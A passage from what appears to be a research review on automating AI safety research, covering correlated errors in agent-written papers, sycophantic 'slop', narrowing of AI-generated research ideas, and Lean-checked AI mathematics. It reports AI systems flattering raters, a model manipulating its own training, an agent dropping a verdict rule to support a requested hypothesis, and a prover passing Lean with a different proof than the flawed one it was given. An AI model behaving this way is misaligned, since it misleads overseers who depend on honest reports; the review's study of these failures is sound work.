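The answer depends almost entirely on the 10%, and researchers might not know that number or even that the assumption exists. Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique to inspect a model's internals. Others are harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues point out that any two papers in a group can be independent of each other even though the group as a whole is connected. A connection can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, all the papers that rely on the assumption that it can't do so become unreliable at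 once.

The arithmetic shows that correlated errors would be dangerous, but not how common they are. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones, but they don't measure this. The similar faults that Fei and colleagues found across eight systems are only weak support for this, since two agents that both tend to overclaim won't necessarily overclaim about the same result. A better test would be how often agents give the same wrong answer to the same question, compared with human experts. Human experts may also share errors often, as physicists did when they agreed for decades that the aether existed.

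### Why later work may not expose the errors

In most fields, later experiments that rely on a result can expose a mistake that reviewers missed. This works if experiments can contradict a mistaken idea and if the harm from being wrong for a while is tolerable.

Research that makes AI more capable usually meets both conditions. Developers train a model, test it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. If an agent recommends a bad idea, the score doesn't rise and the company loses some time and money.

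Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on advanced AI may meet neither condition. If a safety assessment is mistaken, researchers would find out when the system behaves harmfully after its release, and by then the harm may be catastrophic. A mistaken assessment could also weaken later checks, because the approved system would help to assess its successor. Researchers can practise on today's weaker models, which are often easy to catch misbehaving because they write down their intentions as they reason. But methods that work on these models may fail on systems more capable than people.

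This part of the argument depends on whether a flawed assessment would lead to small, visible failures before a large one. If it did, developers could learn from the small ones. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to think that a catastrophe could come first, but they don't estimate how likely that is.

### The case for automating anyway

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), shares many of these concerns but thinks people should try extremely hard to make automation work. If AI speeds up AI development while safety research depends on a few human experts, he expects the experts to run out of time. As an intermediate goal, he proposes building an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best people. He argues that this is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so anyone who could build a safe superintelligence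 unaided could also build this AI.

Carlsmith's optimism comes from looking at how people evaluate different kinds of research. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In ordinary science, researchers have to interpret their results, but experiments and mathematics limit what they can reasonably conclude. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging ordinary science, and he puts much of alignment research in this group, including work on whether auditors can discover a hidden objective in a language model. Such experiments run at the speed of a computer, and researchers can examine the inside of a model far more freely than neuroscientists can examine a brain.

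Carlsmith is less confident about what he calls conceptual research, where people have to reach a verdict without a decisive experiment or proof. His main examples are philosophy and long-range forecasting, where disagreements can last indefinitely. He would automate experimental work first, then use it to find out how far people can trust AI on conceptual work. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find the ones they had missed. They could also withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them.

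He finds commercial incentives somewhat reassuring. Companies want AI that can do biology and engineering, and flattery and cheating would make it worse at that work too, so they have reason to fix these problems even if they care little about safety. But companies might automate AI development long before they automate biology, and the fixes could then come too late.

Carlsmith also concedes that any safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. That step goes wrong in the ten-paper example. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the first trustworthy research agents won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic because they find judgment calls in the experimental work too, such as deciding which behaviours to test for. Neither side estimates how much of the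 work depends on such judgments, although the value of automating the experiments first depends heavily on that proportion.

### Earnest agents and "slop"

People rarely judge research by its content alone. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because professors wrote it. Carlsmith notes that researchers often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, and that this evidence may be harder to get for an AI.

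Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) responds to an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two critics of plans to automate alignment research. Clymer summarises their objection as "garbage-in, garbage-out". They argue that developers want AI to do this research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so they may reward work that repeats their own mistaken opinions.

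Clymer suggests that graders should reward good habits of inquiry by scoring whether an agent changes its mind sensibly in response to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. To limit bias, graders would use questions on which they have no strong views, such as how student-loan policy affects university enrolment, and avoid topics such as gun control. Developers could test the method by withholding data from after 2020 and checking whether the agents can forecast later events or rediscover later findings.

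He argues that the agents don't have to be perfect. If they work about as earnestly as people and flatter no more than people do, the situation is "no worse than if humans performed their research instead". He accepts that agents may be extremely sycophantic by default, and that the plan fails if they care more about approval than truth. Developers would have to rule out that preference at the start, and the agents would have to stay earnest as their tasks became too hard for people to grade.

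This is a good reply to the claim that people can only train an AI to find answers they already know. But the comparison with human researchers leaves out how people correct one another. Clymer wants a "parliament" of agents, trained under slightly different conditions, to debate questions such as whether to release a model. If the agents share most of their training, their agreement may be little more evidence than a single opinion. In the comments, he guesses that people would be fine if they had a very long time for safety research, since human institutions tend to correct their problems eventually. Agents that did decades of research in a few months would not give institutions that much time.

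One commenter thought Clymer had misunderstood what his critics mean by "slop". The commenter said that critics of automated alignment use the word for work that is "very subtly bad" and hard to tell apart from good research. The everyday meaning is close to the Oxford definition, which *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) gives as AI-written material that people often view as "low-quality or inaccurate". For mathematics and unusual algorithms, the commenter felt that finding and fixing a model's mistakes took longer than doing the work from scratch.

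Clymer replied that his argument still holds, because training would teach agents to look for subtle problems and they would find the ones that people can identify. This only partly answers the objection, because although graders can confirm a flaw that an agent points out, they can't penalise it for missing a flaw they missed themselves. If the worst flaws are ones that graders rarely notice, Clymer's argument depends on the habit of looking for flaws carrying over from easier tasks. He says that developers would have to test whether it does.

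In *anti slop interventions*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one participant also worries about work that people only recognise as bad after months or years, and expects AI tools to impress people for longer and longer without becoming fundamentally more reliable. Someone objects that such an AI would also give bad advice about how to build better AI, so progress should stall. The first participant admits this is possible. But a benchmark can quickly expose a bad idea for improving a model's score, while a bad safety argument might go unnoticed for years, so AI could become more capable even if its safety research did not improve.

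Agents could still be useful even if no one trusted their judgment on hard questions. Another commenter on Clymer's post thinks AI with no interesting ideas might speed up safety work by five to ten times, if it could cheaply and quickly do machine-learning tasks that take about a week. A critic answered that such tasks would have to make up more than 90% of the work. If agents did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take a tenth of the time, but it would take half the time if agents did only half the work. The critic doubts that week-long experiments will provide most of the necessary understanding of intelligence, while the commenter thinks fairly ordinary experiments can reduce the risk without that understanding.

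### Measuring what reviewers miss

Researchers could measure how many errors reviewers miss. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a blind test in which AI safety researchers receive faulty AI outputs, or a faulty model, and try to catch the flaws. If they miss fairly simple flaws, they will probably miss more complex ones. The author has not run the test and thinks its current design mostly doesn't work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI assistance to look for them.

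Planted errors may differ from the ones that matter most. The argument about approval concerns errors that arise on their own and survive training because reviewers overlook them. Bowkis and colleagues also propose using tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a non-specialist can't, which would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train a model on the approval of non-specialists and have specialists count its errors before and after training. An increase in the errors that non-specialists miss would be strong evidence that training for approval hides mistakes. If those errors fell as quickly as the ones non-specialists notice, Clymer's hope that good habits carry over to harder tasks would look more plausible.

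To measure correlated errors, researchers could give questions from recently completed research to copies of one model, models from different companies and human experts, then compare how often members of each group give the same wrong answer. The results would help replace the invented 10% in the ten-paper example with an estimate, at least for questions with known answers.

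## Do AI researchers crowd into popular lines of work?

Agents that share a model and its training data may also think of the same ideas, even if every idea is sound. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared human-written papers with 219,655 research ideas that AI agents generated in the same areas. The AI ideas were more similar to each other than the human papers were, and they stayed closer to the work the agents had started from.

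Tang and Yang sorted papers into 155 research areas by grouping those that cite the same earlier work. The areas cover twelve fields and include pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power. They then drew 11,520 sets of five related papers from these areas, covering the years 2020 to 2025. An agent received the titles and abstracts of one set and had to propose a new study.

The study used five agent frameworks. In the simplest, a model answers a single prompt. AI Scientist has the model criticise and revise its idea over five rounds. ResearchAgent develops a problem, a method and an experiment in turn, with other AI agents scoring each stage. Agent Laboratory sets up a conversation between a "postdoc" agent and a "PhD student" agent, and Co-Scientist ranks competing hypotheses in a tournament. Every framework except the single prompt could search for more papers, but only those already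 available when the starting papers came out.

Every framework asked for novelty. Agent Laboratory's instructions even call for an idea that is "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

### Four comparisons with human papers

To compare ideas by meaning, Tang and Yang had a language model extract the research question and method from every idea and every paper. Another model turned each extract into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Texts with similar content get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

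Breadth is the average distance between all pairs of ideas in one research area. For n ideas with arrows e₁ to eₙ, each of length 1, the formula is

Breadth = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

The AI ideas had a breadth of 0.554 and the human papers 0.599, a difference of 7.5%. These values correspond to angles of about 64 and 66 degrees, so the gap is small. But it appeared with every framework and every model, and in eleven of the twelve fields, with no significant difference in mathematics. Mixing models closed only part of the gap, since ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average.

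Tang and Yang also measured how far the agents' ideas were from their starting papers. They averaged the arrows of the five papers and measured the distance from that average to the new idea. They did the same with human papers that later cited at least one of the five. The average distance was 0.322 for the AI ideas and 0.410 for the human papers, and the AI ideas were closer in all twelve fields.

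Tang and Yang also compared the AI ideas and the follow-on papers with where each field went next. They collected the keywords of papers that people published in the following year and kept the most frequent 10%. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of these keywords, and the follow-on papers covered 36.5%.

New ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang looked at the twenty human papers closest in meaning to each idea. They scored each of those papers by the logarithm of its citations (plus one), minus the average for other papers from the same area and year, so a score of 0 is typical. The AI ideas averaged 0.387 and the follow-on papers 0.492.

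| Measure | All AI ideas | Human papers | GPT-5.4 ideas | Human papers compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth within an area | 0.554 | 0.599 | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | 0.289 | 0.411 |
| Share of next year's frequent keywords | 28.5% | 36.5% | 7.3% | 14.2% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.464 |

In one typical case, the agents' starting papers concerned neural networks that analyse graphs (points joined by links) and have to relate points that lie far apart. One paper used random walks along the links and another used polynomial functions. The five frameworks, all running the same model, proposed PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN. Each proposal kept the original problem and reworked the random walks, the polynomials or both.

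Most AI ideas applied a new method to an old question. Of all the AI ideas, 90.4% included a method absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% had a new research question. Language models made these judgments, and in 74% of cases three of them agreed on whether the question was new. Tang and Yang give no comparable figure for human follow-on papers, which also often apply a new method to an old question.

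### Small models and uneven comparisons

Nearly all the ideas came from fairly small models. Four of the five models have between 8 and 35 billion weights. GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model, accounted for 2,400 of 232,800 runs, all with starting papers from 2022. Its ideas were near papers that people cited about as often as the human follow-on work, but they were even more alike than the other models' ideas, and closer to the starting papers than most. So there is no sign that a stronger model would explore more widely, although one model on one year's papers is weak evidence.

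The comparisons with human papers are biased toward finding that the AI ideas are narrow. A follow-on paper had to cite only one of the five starting papers, and it could come from a different area that had borrowed a technique. The agent saw all five papers and had to build on them, so its idea would naturally lie closer to their average. The breadth comparison has a similar bias because Tang and Yang compared the AI ideas with the starting papers. An idea that combines five papers tends to lie between them, so a collection of such ideas can look narrower than the papers even if every combination is new. It would have been fairer to compare the breadth of the AI ideas with that of the follow-on papers.

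Some of the narrowness may come from the prompts. AI Scientist's prompts are addressed to "an experienced AI researcher", and Agent Laboratory's include a question about which machine-learning models and datasets the study will use. Tang and Yang used the same prompts for sociology and cancer. This could explain why Agent Laboratory's ideas were the furthest from the starting papers (0.382) but had the lowest breadth of the five frameworks (0.541). If its agents turned every topic into a machine-learning project, their ideas would differ from the starting papers but resemble each other.

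The sizes of the gaps are uncertain too. The headline gaps are 0.045 for breadth and 0.088 for distance, but Tang and Yang's results for individual fields average about 0.03 and 0.06. The headline citation score for AI ideas, 0.387, is lower than the scores for all five frameworks, which range from 0.411 to 0.427. If the framework scores are right, the AI ideas score about 15% below the human papers, not the 21% that Tang and Yang report. Citations of neighbouring papers are also a weak guide to a paper's own citations, since the correlation between the two scores was only 0.155 among 16,500 human papers.

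The keyword measure favors popular topics because it defines the frontier as whatever people went on to study most. An agent that proposed a brilliant but neglected topic would score nothing for it. Human follow-on papers also have an advantage, since they were written while those topics were becoming common. Low coverage is still informative when the agents' ideas are also close to the starting papers, because it suggests that the agents were mostly extending existing work rather than exploring unfashionable topics.

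The experiment therefore supports only part of the claim that agents crowd into popular work. The agents' ideas clustered, but around papers that Tang and Yang had chosen for them, so the experiment didn't test which areas agents would pick for themselves. Within the assigned areas, their ideas were near less-cited papers and missed many of the next year's popular topics, so the agents don't seem to have been seeking out popular work.

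### Scientists who use AI tools

A larger study looks at scientists who use AI in their research but still choose the questions themselves. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI. It flagged 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves.

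Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers, measured as the "diameter" of the region their embeddings occupied. The range was narrower in all six disciplines studied and in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22% less often when that earlier work used AI. They describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many researchers gather around a popular topic without engaging with each other's work. As further evidence, they report that the closest pairs of papers that did not cite each other were much closer in meaning than the closest pairs that did. However, they had about ten times as many pairs without a citation, which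 weakens this evidence because the closest pair in a larger sample tends to be closer by chance.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Papers that share any one method, such as electron microscopy, might cover less ground than papers in general. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so they could be narrow as a group and still add topics that nobody had studied before.

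Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, but they did look for reasons why scientists use AI on some topics more than others. A topic's prominence, the impact of its papers and its funding priority made almost no difference, whereas the amount of available data seemed to matter a lot. The same would apply to research agents that can only run experiments on a computer, because they would have to work where data already exist.

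Most of the AI in this study is also older than today's language models. The common methods include support vector machines and image-recognition networks. Hao and colleagues call their results for the years since 2023 preliminary. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) has some evidence on language models. Their use first widened the range of research in medicine and later narrowed it.

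*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), however, reports that papers using AI score higher on two measures of novelty, one of which counts new combinations of existing knowledge. The benefit depends heavily on how the scientists use AI. Research could still be narrowing even if individual papers are more novel. If a thousand chemists each apply a neural network to a reaction that nobody has modelled before, every paper contains a new combination, but the papers resemble one another.

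### One question, many methods

Agents don't always converge when they choose how to analyse data. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used a question that 73 human teams had already worked on independently, whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. The human teams had analysed identical data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5, ran each agent twenty times, and compared the results with those of twenty randomly chosen human teams.

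Claude Code fitted about 53 statistical models per run, Codex about 18 and the human teams about 16. Claude Code also used a wider variety of models than Codex. It used ordinary linear regression in 70% of runs and logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no outcomes, also in 70%. Codex used linear regression in 95% of runs and almost never used logistic regression. None of the agents' models exactly matched a human one, but their estimates mostly fell in the same range as the human estimates.

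The agents were more uniform than people in at least one respect. When combining survey questions into a single scale of support for social policy, both agents seemed to pick a more standard set of questions, while the human teams made more varied choices based on theory.

Varied methods did not protect the conclusions from biased instructions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs declaring support rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. The agent left out the rule that was supposed to turn estimates into a verdict. Giving the agents the persona of a researcher opposed to immigration changed their methods but not the average estimates or the verdicts.

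Alizadeh and colleagues fixed the question and the data in advance, so they did not test what agents would choose to study. Their results fit those of Tang and Yang, whose agents nearly always introduced new methods but rarely new questions. In both studies, the agents varied mostly in how they proposed to answer a question.

Tang and Yang's agents also stopped at the proposal, so the study would miss any narrowing that happens once experiments begin. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' projects began with hypotheses like the experts' and dropped the ambitious ones after poor early results. Anthropic also saw variety fall in a team of its own research agents.

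### Stories, metaphors and product ideas

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies in which people wrote or brainstormed with AI, and found a small but statistically significant increase in the similarity of their work. The conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of d = 0.334, a rise in average similarity of about a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would score higher than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

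An earlier analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger loss of diversity, at 0.863 standard deviations. It included only six results, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.398 to 1.328. The newer estimate is based on far more data and is probably more accurate for people who use AI as an assistant.

Autonomous agents may crowd together even more, because no person supplies the ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares lists of ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 with human lists across several datasets. The AI ideas were more alike in every comparison, with effects ranging from d = 0.38 to 5.54. These are old models, and the effects vary too much for an average to be a good guide to any particular task.

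*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes an experiment with metaphors that separates the two roles more directly. The collection of metaphors became less varied when AI supplied the ideas, but stayed varied when people supplied the ideas and AI polished the wording. Research agents that choose their own hypotheses resemble the first case, while a scientist who asks a chatbot to tidy up a draft is closer to the second.

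*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that AI assistance made individual works better and easier to produce, but the works became less diverse as a group as more people adopted it. A small effect on each person could therefore matter a good deal in a field where nearly everyone uses similar models.

In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers who received AI ideas produced more similar stories. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports no significant increase in similarity in a modified repeat with 97 stories, where the ideas came from a range of AI personas. Some of the similarity may therefore come from asking a model for ideas in the same way each time.

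### Why agents might crowd more than people

Human researchers also follow fashions, so an explanation has to account for the difference between agents and people. One candidate is the scientific literature that models learn from and search. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that it contains too many positive results, because researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished. Chauhan measures the distortion with what he calls the null result gap:

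Δ = Pr(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful) − Pr(the hypothesis is true or replicates),

where both probabilities are for hypotheses in the published literature. In psychology, a large project managed to replicate about 36% of 100 studies. If the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan's estimates are about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

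These numbers are rough, because a failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false, and Chauhan picked fields with well-documented replication problems. He also argues that AI systems widen the gap when they search for papers, summarise them and evaluate the resulting ideas. He assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which combine to about 2.18. He based the multipliers loosely on related research and did not measure them in a working AI scientist.

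Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control drains a limited supply of it. Many early papers supported the idea, but a large replication across several laboratories found little evidence for it. If a thousand agents retrieved only the early papers, each could propose another study based on the effect.

This explains unsound research better than it explains crowding. People read the same one-sided literature, so that alone can't explain why agents would cluster more than people do. People might cluster less because they also learn from their own failed experiments and hear about others from colleagues, while an agent usually starts with only the written record. None of these studies tested this. A simple experiment would be to give some agents a list of failed attempts in their area and check whether their ideas are more varied than other agents'.

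Preference training, in which a model learns from human judgments of its answers, is another possible cause, because it can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose a model is equally likely to propose research direction A or B, and raters prefer A 55% of the time. In a common form of this training, the odds of choosing A are multiplied by

exp((r_A − r_B) / β),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two directions and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. A 55% preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the model proposes A 88% of the time. The raters were nearly indifferent, but most of the variety is gone.

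The arithmetic shows that the mechanism could work, but not that it caused the crowding in Tang and Yang's experiment. Testing that would require comparing the same model before and after preference training, which they did not do. The weaker models' ideas were also narrower than human papers, but those models all learned from large amounts of overlapping text, so shared training data could produce the same pattern.

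Some evidence suggests that shared data leads models to make similar errors. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites research on leading models from four companies, which found correlations above 0.8 between their errors in chemistry and physics. The researchers attributed this to overlapping training text. The finding supports the worry about correlated errors in the ten-paper example, and it suggests that switching to another company's model may add less independence than one would hope. But correlated errors don't show that models also choose the same research topics.

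If models share assumptions, an AI reviewer might also prefer the ideas that an AI author was already likely to have. In *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, a survey of AI systems for science, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI evaluators are weak at judging novelty and tend to be too lenient. Leniency alone wouldn't narrow a field, since a reviewer that accepts everything leaves the mix of topics unchanged. To narrow it, the reviewer would have to reject unusual ideas more often than familiar ones of the same quality.

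Tang and Yang's results give little support to this last explanation. ResearchAgent and Co-Scientist both use AI agents to score or rank ideas before choosing one, yet they had the highest breadth of the five frameworks, at 0.570 and 0.563. The single prompt, which involves no review, reached 0.546. ResearchAgent and Co-Scientist could also search the literature, which may have offset some narrowing by the reviewers. But AI Scientist could search too, and its breadth was 0.548, almost the same as the single prompt's.

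## Can formal proof certify AI-written mathematics?

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a computer test every step, which is a stricter check than human or AI review. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* describes writing these formal proofs as tedious work that used to require a lot of expertise. AI systems became much better at it in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI has since published hundreds of AI-written mathematical results, many of them with formal proofs.

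### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI's formal proofs are in Lean, a programming language. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that computer code was correct. Mathematicians later began using it to check arguments they found hard to trust. Peter Scholze, for example, wanted to convince himself that one of his own results was right.

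A Lean file contains both a statement and its proof, written as code. Take the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In Lean the statement could be:

`theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : x ≥ -1) : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 ≥ 0`

The first brackets introduce a real number x, the second contain the assumption about it, and the conclusion follows the last colon. In the proof, which comes next, authors rarely spell out every elementary step. They call tactics, small programs that search for the steps. For example, an author might point out that (x − 1)²(x + 1) is a product of two non-negative numbers and let a tactic show by algebra that it equals x³ − x² − x + 1.

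Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step of the proof that the tactics produce against Lean's logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Readers therefore don't have to trust the tactics or the AI that calls them. An author can skip part of a proof with the keyword "sorry", or add an unproved assumption as an axiom, but Lean can list both for any theorem.

The kernel could have a bug. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) reports that a kernel bug briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, in the summer of 2026. Such bugs matter more when an AI writes the proof, because rewarding an agent for accepted proofs could lead it to look for them. One safeguard is to check the proof with several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new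 results* notes that versions exist in different programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

If Lean's kernel works and the proof has no holes or extra axioms, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the code. This guarantee covers every case, not just those someone tested. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, whether the accompanying paper's argument is correct, or whether the result is useful.

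The formal statement is surprisingly easy to get wrong. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a hypothetical textbook that defines a number using an unchecked assumption. In a simple version of the example, n is the smallest natural number for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers, and r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so r does not exist either. However, a standard Lean function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The proof is valid for r = 1, but the textbook's definition gives r no value.

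### Translating textbooks and Fermat's Last Theorem

In autoformalisation, an AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a language such as Lean. In the spring of 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks, producing 45,000 verified definitions and theorems. Bastounis and colleagues describe the problems Lean users found in them. Jack McCarthy read one book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the material on algebraic geometry proved only what was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. All of the code had passed Lean's checks. Meta had also checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly by using other AIs.

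A much larger translation went better. In September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines of code that agents had produced in eleven days. Experts concluded that the proof worked. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been formalising a more modern proof of the same theorem, congratulated the company on finishing before him.

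The difference probably comes partly from how many statements people had to check. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, and Mereja reports that a comparison program confirmed that Anthropic's statement matched the one in Mathlib. Even if some intermediate definition in the 13 million lines were odd, the theorem would still follow, because the kernel had checked the whole proof. In a textbook, each definition and theorem matters in its own right, so someone has to compare each one with the original.

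Formalisation can also expose mistakes in mathematics written by people. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's work.

### From Navier-Stokes to 722 manuscripts

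The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for a solution to each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that such a breakdown can happen. The company published both a paper and a Lean formalisation.

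International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof, and that another model then spent 17 hours formalising it. The Clay Institute had not yet accepted the result. Two mathematicians working on related questions, Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denied. More than 8,000 people signed a mathematicians' statement criticising OpenAI for publishing too quickly to write the work up properly or credit earlier research.

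On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the main results had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned that the unformalised results might contain errors and described the manuscripts as raw research data.

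OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. This is drift on a very small scale, because one mistake spread to later work within a single release. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation (Infobae, 2026). Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in frontier mathematics.

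None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, which is modest evidence that formalisation helps. But the lack of withdrawals among the formalised results could also mean few people had examined them. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a 12 November post on Buzzard's Xena blog, advised readers to run several tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and noted that no one had done this systematically for OpenAI's release.

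Buzzard read thirty of the manuscripts, all related to his field, number theory. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a formal proof. He expected mathematicians to take some time to accept the results.

One of the best-known results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, remained unchecked in late November. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times the proof had made his work easier by removing some technical difficulties. He was glad the problem was solved but did not know whether anyone understood the proof. If the proof is wrong, the mistake could spread beyond OpenAI's own papers.

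### A wrong proof that Lean appeared to confirm

The Navier-Stokes paper came with a Lean proof, so readers might assume that Lean had checked the argument in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues show why this does not follow. Their simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but they supplied a wrong proof:

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0, since both factors are non-negative.

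The factorisation is wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) = 1. Even if it were right, the proof would fail because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. They gave this argument to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked for the same proof in Lean. It returned code that compiled, but the code used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that the "translation" had passed Lean would conclude that the written proof was sound.

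This happens because developers count the AI as successful when Lean accepts its code. The AI starts with a formal statement and a written proof, and revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the code proves the statement, so a completely new argument counts as much as a faithful translation of the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation cannot pass, and the AI can succeed only by finding a different proof.

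Something similar happened with the Navier-Stokes paper. One step concerns an operation N, which takes a particular combination of a function's derivatives. The proof has to reverse this operation, and needs to limit how rough the result can become. The paper claims that

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

where ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order m can reach, and Cₘ does not depend on F. In other words, anyone who can bound the first m + 4 derivatives of F can bound the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives of F. It assumes more to reach the same conclusion, so it is weaker.

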